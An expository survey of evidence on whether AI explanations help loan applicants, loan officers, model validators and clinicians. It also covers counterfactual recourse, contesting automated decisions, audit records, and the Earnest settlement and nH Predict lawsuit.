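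*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that clinicians sometimes relied too much on AI when they were short of time or found an explanation highly reassuring. None of the imaging studies followed clinicians long enough to show whether they get better at judging explanations or stop reading them, and the reviewers found hardly any measurement of patient outcomes.

A hospital that already uses a model with heat maps could gather some of this missing evidence fairly cheaply. With ethical approval, it could hide the maps for a random half of patients, leave the model's advice unchanged, and compare the accuracy of clinicians' diagnoses in the two groups once later tests had shown who was ill.

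## Testing whether explanations help lenders and loan applicants

In a hospital, explanations mostly go to the clinician. A lender's explanations may go to three people: a refused applicant deciding whether to accept or challenge the refusal, a loan officer deciding whether to follow the model's score, and a model validator deciding whether the bank should use the model at all. The applicant usually gets the explanation after the refusal, so it can inform only the applicant's own decision.

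### Applicants looking for mistakes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer credit, has tested whether explanations help people notice that a lender's decision is wrong. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults from an online panel to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each person saw five profiles in turn, each with the lender's decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. The researchers warned participants that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for each correct answer. The algorithm was a small decision tree built from real credit files to predict missed payments over the next 12 months.

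One of the five decisions was a correct acceptance and one was a correct refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant's profile showed no debt collection accounts, but the algorithm had used a figure of one.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** The algorithm refused someone because of a single debt collection account, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low card use.
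- **Relevant factor ignored.** The algorithm refused someone with a late payment and heavy card use, ignoring an income of £280,000.

Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random. The "all data" version listed six facts about the applicant, whether or not the algorithm had used them, with the source of each and the average for past applicants. The "factors used" version listed only the facts the algorithm had used, with how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The "combined" version added sources and averages to the factors used. The fourth version also gave the rule behind the decision, such as refusing anyone with a debt collection account.

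The table shows the percentage of people who judged each decision correctly with "all data", and how many percentage points the other versions differed from that. Differences of two points or more are statistically significant.

| Decision | All data | Factors used | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
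| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The full list of data did best overall because it helped people challenge flawed logic. It made wrong data slightly harder to catch, but 92% of the people who saw the list still challenged the refusal based on wrong data.

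The difference is larger if an applicant also has to give the right reason. In the experiment, the lender would reconsider only for a valid reason, and people who challenged a decision had to pick their reason from a list. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that 69% of those who challenged the wrong-data refusal after seeing all the data correctly blamed the data, compared with 78% to 80% in the other groups. If we combine this with the share who challenged at all, about 64% of the "all data" group challenged that refusal for the right reason, against 73% to 76% of the others. The "all data" group did clearly better when the algorithm had ignored a relevant factor, with about 31% challenging for the right reason, against 14% to 17% of the others.

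An American adverse action notice resembles the "factors used" version, and Colorado's new right to see the data resembles "all data". These results suggest that applicants might benefit from getting both, but the experiment did not test that, because even the "combined" version left out the facts the algorithm did not use.

### Why more detail made people worse at judging

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, one for each kind of mistake. The first is that a simple error is easier to spot when there is less to read. In the wrong-data case, the full list had six rows, while "factors used" had only the row with the error.

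The second is that a description of the algorithm's logic encourages people to check whether the lender followed that logic, not whether the logic makes sense. Someone who reads that the lender refuses anyone with a debt collection account, and sees that the applicant has one, may conclude that the decision is correct. The best evidence comes from comparing the two "combined" versions, which differed only in whether they included the printed rule. Adding the rule cut the share of people who challenged the over-weighted factor from 71% to 59%, and the share who challenged the ignored factor from 36% to 31%.

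Part of the full list's advantage may simply be that it showed the applicant's income, £180,000 or £280,000, next to an average of £43,166. The other versions left income out because the algorithm had not used it, so participants had to remember it from the profile. This could explain why "all data" beat "factors used", but not why printing the rule made participants do worse. Neither "combined" version showed income in these cases.

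People who saw more about the algorithm's workings felt better informed. Between 74% and 78% of them said they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw the "all data" version. Slightly more felt confident about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong (76% to 78%, compared with 72%), and more could identify the change most likely to get an application accepted (83% to 85%, compared with 67%). Yet they made worse judgements on average, so a lender that tested its letters only by asking customers whether they felt informed would have chosen the wrong one.

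Earlier experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) produced a similar result. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw how the model calculated its estimate, while others saw only the estimate. Those who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people less able to correct the model's large mistakes, such as overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that people had too much information to take in, which is close to the FCA team's first hypothesis.

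The FCA experiment has three important limits. Its algorithm's whole rule could be stated in a sentence or two, which is not possible for any deep model. Participants also had the correct profile on screen, whereas a real applicant may not remember how many accounts went to debt collectors. Real applicants would therefore probably catch fewer data errors. Finally, three of the four refusals were wrong, presumably a far higher share than in ordinary lending. Someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, but about 94% of participants accepted the correct refusal, so they clearly did not follow this strategy.

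The right answer is debatable in two of the cases. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their own prediction of missed payments, but a cautious lender might reasonably refuse someone who was using 80% of a £2,000 limit, whatever their income. Every group also received an explanation, so the study compares explanations with each other but does not show that any is better than none.

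Consumers' preferences can also depend on the outcome. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that counterfactuals were generally unpopular, except after bad news such as a refused loan. Applicants have most use for a counterfactual then, but the study measured preferences, not whether people made better decisions.

### Loan officers with real applications

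An explanation that a loan officer sees before deciding can affect the loan itself. The best evidence that it does comes from small loans in Asia. In *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), Lu and Zhang ran a field experiment with the evaluators of a large microloan company. The company operated in China, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Better together* (2025). They varied how much information the evaluators had about each applicant and whether the algorithm's recommendation came with an explanation.

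Evaluators did not improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had only extensive information or only an explanation. When they had both, significantly fewer borrowers defaulted than under the algorithm alone, and the gap between men and women narrowed. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider the case and connect facts they had overlooked. This seems plausible, because an explanation can show evaluators what the model relied on, but they need other information to know that the model is wrong.

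A second field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, also compared limited and rich information, with and without the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators working with the algorithm outperformed both the algorithm alone and people alone in all four conditions. In both experiments, people given an explanation could improve on the algorithm, but the results conflict on whether they need one to do so.

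Tian Lu, who worked on both experiments, said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the explanations did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but that they chose better when to disagree. To see why this matters, suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 applications and an officer overrides it 60 times.

| | Overrides that correct a mistake | Overrides that create a mistake | Correct decisions |
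|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 25 | 35 | 890 |
| With an explanation | 40 | 20 | 920 |

The officer overrides the model equally often in both rows, but the overrides make decisions worse in the first row and better in the second. A bank that monitored only the override rate would miss this difference.

In the experiment, evaluators' overrides were much more likely to improve the decision when they noticed that the algorithm's rationale seemed contradictory. For example, it might count a steady job in an applicant's favour and frequent job changes against the same applicant. Such a contradiction does not prove that the score is wrong, since a deep model may have learned an odd but real pattern. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse, but Lu reports that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who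 later defaulted.

In these experiments, evaluators saw the explanation before making the loan decision, and it changed what they decided. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent. It is unclear whether the results apply to mortgage underwriters, who may have more documents to read and less freedom to overrule a score.

### People playing the part of lenders

Most other experiments put members of the public in the lender's place, and their results are less encouraging. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) used a peer-to-peer lending task to test explanations that gave the expected financial result of each choice. The AI's wrong recommendations included two to grant a loan and two to refuse one. People followed the AI more with these explanations than with a list of important factors or no explanation,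 especially when its recommendation was wrong. This was a pilot study, but the result makes sense because an expected profit is calculated from the same prediction as the recommendation, so it repeats any error in that prediction.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 participants judged loan applications on their own, then saw an AI model's advice and could change their decisions. Participants who could question an assistant about the model understood it better and trusted it more than those who got a dashboard of explanations, but both groups relied too heavily on its advice. Using a language model to make the conversation more natural increased this over-reliance.

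The type of explanation may matter more than how easy people find it to understand. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared no AI, AI advice alone, and advice with one of four explanations. Counterfactuals improved accuracy even though participants found them harder to understand, while listing each factor's Shapley value did not. However, the benefit of counterfactuals came partly from people following the AI more when it was right. Each participant judged only eight applications after the practice round, so the result supports testing counterfactuals with loan officers but not yet adopting them.

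Explanations can also change what people believe about borrowers in general. In *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, participants played investors who decided whether to trust real people with money, based on how those people had said they would behave in an earlier study. LIME explanations changed how much weight investors gave to different facts. They also changed investors' beliefs about which facts mattered, but mainly when the explanation agreed with what the investor already thought. A loan officer who learned from explanations this way could become more certain of a mistaken belief and apply it to applications that the model never scored.

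### When lenders choose not to look

All these experiments showed the explanation to the person deciding, but a loan officer at a bank may have to click to see it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real $10,000 loans. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that around 80% of them chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when one was available.

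Participants who earned more if the loans were repaid were more eager to see the scores but more likely to avoid explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race or gender. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. The difference almost disappeared when the researcher replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so people were not simply avoiding extra reading. Some seem to have preferred not to know that a profitable recommendation might be discriminatory.

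Participants who did look at the explanation were more likely to overrule the AI when they learned that it had penalised women or non-white borrowers. A bank that pays its loan officers based on repayment could therefore have an accurate explanation available for every loan and still find that explanations rarely influence decisions, because officers don't look at them.

People also undervalued explanations for a reason unrelated to fairness. In a second experiment, the AI labelled an applicant high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the applicant had spent the gap studying for a professional certificate. This should have made an explanation more valuable, because it could show whether the gap had caused the label and so whether to distrust the label. Instead, the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%.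 It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher guided them through the reasoning. Lu and Zhang's evaluators did better when they had both an explanation and plenty of information, but Chan's participants did not expect the two to be useful together.

### How little research involves working lenders

Only the two microloan experiments tested explanations on people who evaluate loans for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how people rely on AI advice, lists only a few studies of lending decisions.

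Other studies of working lenders examine their freedom to depart from a score. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, randomly gave half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan records from a company that lends to small businesses. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more "soft" information, meaning impressions and context that are hard to quantify. This fits Lu and Zhang's finding that people need information of their own to improve on a model, but it does not show whether explanations help them use it.

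Registered trials may provide more evidence. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, plan to vary the AI signals that loan officers see based on each officer's past decisions. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* describes a plan to give an AI assistant to randomly selected officers at a bank. Meanwhile, a bank can at least log whether its officers open an explanation before they submit a decision. Explanations generated only afterwards, to fill in the adverse action notice, cannot have helped anyone decide about the loan.

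### Validators looking for faults

Validators use explanations to check whether something is wrong with a model. The best-known evaluation of tools for this purpose was published in 2022 by FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. They tested products from seven companies and open-source methods on simple and complex credit models. For refused applicants, they checked whether the factors a tool identified had affected the score more than randomly chosen factors. Some tools reliably identified the important factors, even for complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything.

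The evaluation also covered unequal outcomes between groups of applicants. Some tools could identify the factors most closely linked to a disparity, but removing those factors did little to reduce it, probably because correlated inputs remained. An explanation can therefore help a validator find a problem without showing how to fix it. Software that searched many alternative models for a fairer one reduced disparities more.

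Blattner and Spiess, with Scott Nelson of the University of Chicago, also studied what a regulator should ask to see when it can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. They showed that describing the model's average behaviour, as standard explanation tools do, is generally inefficient. Explanations work better when they target the way the lender's interests might diverge from the public's, such as over racial disparities. In their lending data, complex models under such targeted oversight performed better than simple models that a regulator could read in full. A validator could do the same by first listing the most worrying possible faults and then choosing an explanation that would reveal them.

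Validators still have to notice the problems these tools can reveal. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists working with data that contained deliberate problems, such as duplicated records and missing values, and then surveyed 197 more. The participants used either SHAP or an interpretable additive model. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The data concerned incomes rather than loans, but a credit validator would use the same kinds of chart.

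Research on credit models more often shows that explanations can be produced than that they expose faults. *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025), for example, applies SHAP and LIME to models of different complexity trained on loans from the Prosper marketplace. A bank could include results like these in its validation file without learning whether they would help a reader catch a bad model.

Language models can make such a file more readable. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) tested three of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on LendingClub data. With carefully controlled prompts, the models reliably reproduced the order of factors given by SHAP or by a credit model's own coefficients. When they had to produce explanations independently, their rankings matched those references poorly. Stronger models may have improved on this, but even a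 summary that matched SHAP perfectly would only restate SHAP's result in clearer language, so it would not give a validator independent evidence.

A bank could test its validation process by planting faults in copies of a credit model. One copy might use a column recorded after the outcome, such as the amount recovered from defaulters, and another might treat missing incomes as zero. Some validators would get explanations and others only the usual performance figures. The bank would then count the faults each group found and the false alarms it raised on sound copies. An attribution would probably expose the recovery column quickly, because that column would rank near the top. The missing incomes would be harder to find, because income is a plausible factor and its ranking would look normal. Validators would also need the explanations before the bank approved the model, while they could still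 stop it.

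## Helping people change or challenge a decision, and holding institutions to account

A refused applicant can change their circumstances and apply again, which researchers call recourse, or contest the refusal. Recourse requires knowing what to change, and contesting requires evidence of a mistake. A regulator or court that wants to know whether a lender treats its customers properly also needs information beyond any one person's case.

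### Searching for the smallest change that reverses a decision

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals as a way to give people useful information without describing the inside of a model. The software looks for an altered applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but would have received the other decision. It does this by minimising

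λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the altered applicant's score, y′ is the score they need, and d measures how much the altered applicant differs from the original. The weight λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with making a large change. The software raises λ until the altered score is close enough to the target.

The refused applicant's risk in the small credit network has to fall from 0.72 to below 0.5, and the changes that would achieve this can be found by hand. Cutting utilisation from 0.9 to just below 0.68 is enough on its own, and so is cutting missed payments from 0.8 to just below 0.43. Raising income alone never gets the risk below 0.52, even though income had a positive attribution against two of the three reference applicants.

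Which change counts as the smallest depends on how the lender measures d.

| How the lender measures a change | Smallest change that gets the loan |
|---|---|
| Add up the changes on the 0-to-1 scales | Utilisation to just below 0.68 |
| Divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people (say 0.3 for missed payments and 0.1 for the others), then add up | Missed payments to just below 0.43 |
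| Straight-line distance | Utilisation to about 0.75, missed payments to 0.71 and income to 0.46 |

Wachter and colleagues used a measure of the second kind, which treats a change as large if few people differ by that much. All three answers are correct, but none is based on what the applicant can do. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so following the second answer means waiting for the old ones to drop off the record. If the applicant owes $9,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, following the first answer means repaying a little over $2,200, which the applicant may not be able to afford.

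Developers can restrict the search by holding fixed anything the applicant cannot change and penalizing difficult changes, but they still have to guess which changes the applicant would find difficult. Offering several options and letting the applicant choose seems better, but there may be far too many to list. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. A lender that shows only a few of them therefore decides which options the applicant gets to consider.

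### When good advice fails

A counterfactual describes the model that produced the refusal, and the lender may have replaced that model by the time the applicant returns. Suppose the applicant spends six months reducing utilisation to 0.67, which would have lowered the risk to 0.49 under the original model. Meanwhile, the lender retrains the network, and the weight on h2 (borrowing out of proportion to income) rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The applicant's risk is now 0.52, so the lender refuses them again even though they did what it suggested.

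Bordt and colleagues found that this advice can be fragile. They generated counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model and tested them on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision about the same person. Fewer than half still worked. More would probably work on a retrained version of the same model than on a different kind of model, but two models can refuse the same person and require different changes to reverse the refusal.

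The lender could build in a margin by advising the applicant to get utilisation down to 0.6. That would have worked with either version of the network, but it would have cost the applicant another $800. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a stated period. This seems fairer, because the lender decides when to retrain and the applicant can't prepare for it.

Advice can also get an applicant approved without making them more likely to repay. The applicant could ask the card company to raise the limit from $10,000 to $13,300, which would bring utilisation just under 0.68 even if they repaid nothing. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes recourse as changing both the decision and the fact it depends on, so that the applicant gets the loan and also repays it. A higher limit changes only the decision.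 If many applicants did this, low utilisation would become a poorer sign that someone will repay, and the lender would have to retrain the model, which could make the advice useless for the next applicant.

### Contesting starts from the possibility of a mistake

Suppose the missed payments on file belong to someone with a similar name, and the applicant's true figure is 0.3. Their risk should have been 0.42, and the lender should have approved the loan. Advice to repay $2,200 would describe the model accurately, and the applicant would get the loan by following it. But they would have paid to make up for the lender's error, which would still be on file.

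Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions that are easy to confuse. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true chance of repayment for people with the applicant's characteristics x, and τ the minimum chance the lender requires.

- The **normatively correct** decision is to approve if y = 1.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is to approve if p(x) > τ. It is the right decision given what those characteristics show, even if the borrower later defaults through bad luck.
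- The **actual** decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

On this account, contesting a decision means showing that it differs from one of the first two. "Normative" here refers only to the lender's own aim of lending to people who will repay, so the applicant does not have to persuade the lender to adopt new values. This should make a well-supported challenge hard to reject. However, this narrow definition also excludes some of the most serious complaints, such as that the threshold is too strict or that the model discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they set ethical objections aside because other researchers already discuss them widely.

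They arrange possible findings in four levels, with the strongest grounds for reversing a decision at the top.

| Level | What the applicant has shown | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether this person would repay | Relevant facts the lender overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not what this person's true characteristics justify | Wrong input data; equally good models that disagree |
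| Somewhere contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision for some similar case | Counterfactuals or anchors, combined with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar case | LIME, combined with a correct intuition |

When the data on file are correct, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. Normative mistakes, the top level, are not part of this chain. The evidence can justify refusing someone who would have repaid, and a refusal based on bad evidence can be right by luck. Normative mistakes are also nearly impossible to prove, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

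### Why a strange explanation does not prove a decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 800 German loan records, kept another 200 to test it, and found an applicant whom the tree refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. This counterfactual conflicts with the sensible expectations that nearly identical applications should get the same decision and that asking for more money should not help. It shows that the model is flawed, but not that the refusal was wrong.

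An artificial example, adapted from one in their paper, shows why. Each applicant has a single characteristic x, between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong. It estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

| x (true chance of repaying) | Model's estimate | Decision | Correct on the evidence? |
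|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Refuse | No |

The applicant at 0.20 can point out that someone almost identical, at 0.26, would get the loan. One of the two decisions must be wrong, but it is the approval. In both of the last two rows, a LIME explanation would give x a slope of −2, which wrongly implies that a better value of x makes repayment less likely. Only one of these two applicants was treated correctly, so the slope cannot show which decision was wrong.

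The same problem affects anchors, the short if–then rules. An anchor might state that the lender refuses anyone with a low bank balance who wants a long loan, while an experienced loan officer knows that people with large savings are safe borrowers whatever their balance. The conflict shows that the model gets some people wrong, but not which ones. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that their results hold for all three kinds of explanation even when the person's intuition is correct. Intuitions about lending are often wrong. For example, an exceptionally high income can come from irregular self-employment, which makes the loan riskier.

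The proofs look sound, but few real disputes require the standard they set. An applicant who shows that borrowing 38 more would reverse their refusal has given the lender a very good reason to look at the file again, and a reason to doubt the model, even without proving that they deserve the loan. The German tree was right only 68% of the time on data in which 70% of borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate.

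An explanation may also help an applicant find stronger evidence, even if it is not sufficient evidence itself, so the line between the two is less sharp than the table suggests. An explanation that lists the values used can reveal wrong data, which is one of the stronger kinds of evidence. In the FCA's experiment, over 90% of participants challenged the refusal that relied on a nonexistent debt collection account.

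### Evidence that can overturn a decision

**Equally good models that disagree.** Building a model involves choices that the lender has no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random numbers used as starting weights. Suppose a lender trains 100 versions that differ only in such choices and are about equally accurate. For one applicant, 70 versions lead to a refusal and 30 to an approval. If refusal is correct on the evidence, 30 versions are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A version picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of getting this applicant wrong. In general,

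chance of a wrong decision ≥ min(share refusing, share approving)

This is weaker evidence than it appears. The 30% is the chance that a version picked at random would approve the applicant. It is not the probability that a particular refusal is wrong, because if refusal was correct, all 70 refusing versions were right. The applicant can fairly complain that the outcome depended partly on chance. A lender could address that complaint by averaging the 100 versions, but might well still refuse this applicant.

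All 100 versions could also agree and be wrong, because misleading past loan records may lead them to the same mistake. A small set can also miss disagreement. If one version in ten would approve the applicant, five randomly chosen versions will all refuse about 59% of the time. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that the lender draw its set at random and without reference to the applicant, so that it cannot pick versions that happen to agree. The bound also assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the version it used.

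**Wrong input data.** An applicant who finds an error also has to show that it changed the decision. If the true figure for missed payments is 0.3, the risk falls to 0.42 and the refusal should be reversed, but at 0.5 the risk is still 0.54 and the refusal stands. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting applicants check this through "what-if" access, where they could enter a limited number of alternative values and see the model's result. The same service would let someone seeking recourse test their own plans, such as paying off one card instead of another.

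They assume that the model gives the right decision whenever the data are right. This is a strong assumption for a deep model, but a lender can hardly object to it without arguing that the model it used to refuse the applicant is unreliable. A more practical objection is that enough queries could reveal commercial secrets or help people game the score, which is a reason to limit how many queries are allowed.

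**Overlooked facts.** A model uses only the inputs it was built to take. The applicant may show that the missed payments all date from a long stay in hospital and that they have since returned to work. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence and support their use with a theorem. If the lender makes the best possible predictions both with and without the extra facts, using those facts should not increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

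The proof works for a threshold of 0.5, as in the running example, but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender requires more than a 90% chance of repayment, and 94 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The lender approves all 100 and makes 6 mistakes. An extra document then splits the applicants into two groups of 50. All 50 in the first group would repay, but only 44 in the second would. The second group's chance of repayment is 88%, so the lender refuses all 50, including the 44 who would have repaid. The extra evidence has raised the number of mistakes from 6 to 44.

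The lender is still better off. Requiring a 90% chance of repayment makes sense if one default costs as much as wrongly refusing nine good payers, and at that ratio the total cost of mistakes falls from 54 to 44. The theorem holds if we count the cost of mistakes instead of their number. But the applicants who receive those 44 refusals may not consider this an improvement.

There is also a practical difficulty, since applicants will mostly submit facts that help them. The lender has no model trained on hospital letters, so a person has to decide how much this letter should count. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, and argue that lenders should be most willing to hear new evidence when the model is inaccurate or unsure about the applicant. The lender therefore needs an officer with the authority to change the decision.

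They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The case is fairly strong for correcting data and submitting further facts, because the regulation requires accurate data and lets people give their view of a solely automated decision. It is weaker for disagreement between models. The European court's credit judgments require lenders to explain the procedure they actually used, but do not go as far as requiring them to train other models and report the results.

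Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, are more optimistic about explanations, provided they take the form of arguments. They describe one approach that represents a past legal case as three rules, with one favouring each side and a third determining which of those two wins. In a loan case, missed payments might count towards refusal, a documented illness might count towards approval, and the illness might take priority if payments have resumed. An applicant could then dispute a particular rule or its priority. This suits decisions that people or software derive from written rules. A deep model has no such rules, so someone would have to construct the arguments from its outputs, and a persuasive argument could still misrepresent how the model reached its decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real judicial settings as future work.

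### When the institution chooses the explanation

Some failures are hard to see in any one person's case. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a model that was about twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. A family could not have discovered this disparity even from a perfect explanation of its own score, because the disparity depends on how the model treated thousands of other families. Finding such a pattern requires comparing many cases, and the institution that holds them may not want it found.

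Bordt and colleagues base their objection to post-hoc explanations on this conflict of interest. When developers are debugging their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. When a bank has refused a loan and the applicant might challenge it, the bank benefits from an explanation that is difficult to challenge. It also makes four choices that affect what the explanation contains:

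- which explanation method to use
- the settings of that method
- which of many similarly accurate models to deploy
- the reference data

The bank can make any of these choices without falsifying anything. On one diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP values for the same patient could be quite different even when the predictions matched. In the credit example, changing the reference applicant moved utilisation from the first reason for refusal to the last. Since several explanations can be correct, an outsider may have no grounds for saying the bank chose the wrong one.

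Explanations can also look convincing when a model has learned no real relationship in the data. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses, reaching 96% accuracy, and another of the same type on random labels. The two models' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

They advise an outside examiner to ignore the institution's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. The examiner would need to be able to run the model anyway, even just to check that an explanation is consistent with it.

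This seems right for an investigation into discrimination, but the claim that explanations then become useless goes too far. A lender's adverse action notice has to be accurate, so an examiner may need to check the explanation it gives. A model with forty inputs also has too many combinations to test them all, so the examiner needs some way to choose which to test. The examiner can generate their own explanations for this, which is compatible with Bordt and colleagues' main point that the party under examination should not design the test.

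They conclude that anyone unwilling to give institutions this discretion has to ban black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests this where the parties have opposing interests. This may not hold, because a lender could search through many equally accurate interpretable models for the one whose curves look least suspicious.

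### The records a reviewer needs

A review usually takes place months after the decision, when the model may have changed and the people involved may have forgotten the case. If the lender has kept only the current model, a reviewer who reruns the refused applicant's file will get a risk of 0.77 instead of 0.72, because of the retraining described above. Nobody can then check the original score or the reasons given for it. The table lists what the lender should have saved when it made the decision.

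| Record | Entry for the refused applicant | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The network with its original weights | Whether running it again gives 0.72 |
| Inputs | Utilisation 0.9, missed payments 0.8 and income 0.4, with the source of each | Whether the facts were right and belonged to this person |
| Reference and method | Applicant C, exact Shapley values, chosen before the application arrived | Whether the lender picked a comparison to suit the case |
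| Threshold | 0.5, with who approved it and when | Whether the lender applied the same cutoff to everyone |
| Human action | Who reviewed the case, what they opened, how long they spent and what they decided | Whether a person really considered the decision |
| Reason for any override | None, because the officer followed the score | Whether officers make exceptions for some groups more than others |

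The last two rows are the easiest to fill in badly. A tick in a box marked "reviewed" does not show that anyone read the file. An officer who gives the reason for an override weeks later, after a complaint, may describe what sounds acceptable instead of what they were thinking. It is better to require the reason before the system accepts the override. Officers who follow the score also need to leave some record, because over-reliance means failing to override the score when they should.

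Patterns are visible only when individual records are combined, so a lender should be able to report refusals, overrides and successful challenges by group and by model version. A hospital or insurer could do the same for treatment decisions.

### The settlement with Earnest

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by Massachusetts. The central allegation was that Earnest failed to reduce the risk of its AI underwriting models harming non-white and non-citizen consumers, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest used a three-stage process with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early.

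Most of the alleged failures were in management. The National Law Review reports that the state accused Earnest of not testing its models for fair-lending risks and of poorly overseeing both the models and staff overrides. A student who was refused a loan could not have discovered either problem from a list of reasons. Attributing the score to its inputs would also have missed the knockout rules if those rules operated separately from the score. The case therefore depended mainly on outcomes across groups and on whether the company had tested and supervised its system.

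No court decided whether the allegations were true. The parties signed an assurance of discontinuance, which takes the place of a court order, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) reports that Earnest must develop and maintain a detailed governance structure and report regularly on its compliance. In Bovens's terms, these requirements give the state a continuing role as a forum, which a single payment would not have done.

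The case relied partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the CFPB has since removed the effects test from its regulation under that act. But the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* also invokes the state's Consumer Protection Act, so the federal change probably does not prevent Massachusetts from bringing similar cases.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth has gone further into a company's internal records. It concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, describes the lead plaintiff's case in the newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The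 insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The families sued in November 2023. Federal law blocked several of their claims, but the court allowed them to argue breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that it used nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes these decisions. The dispute is about who or what made the decisions, so a faithful explanation of nH Predict's estimate would not settle it.

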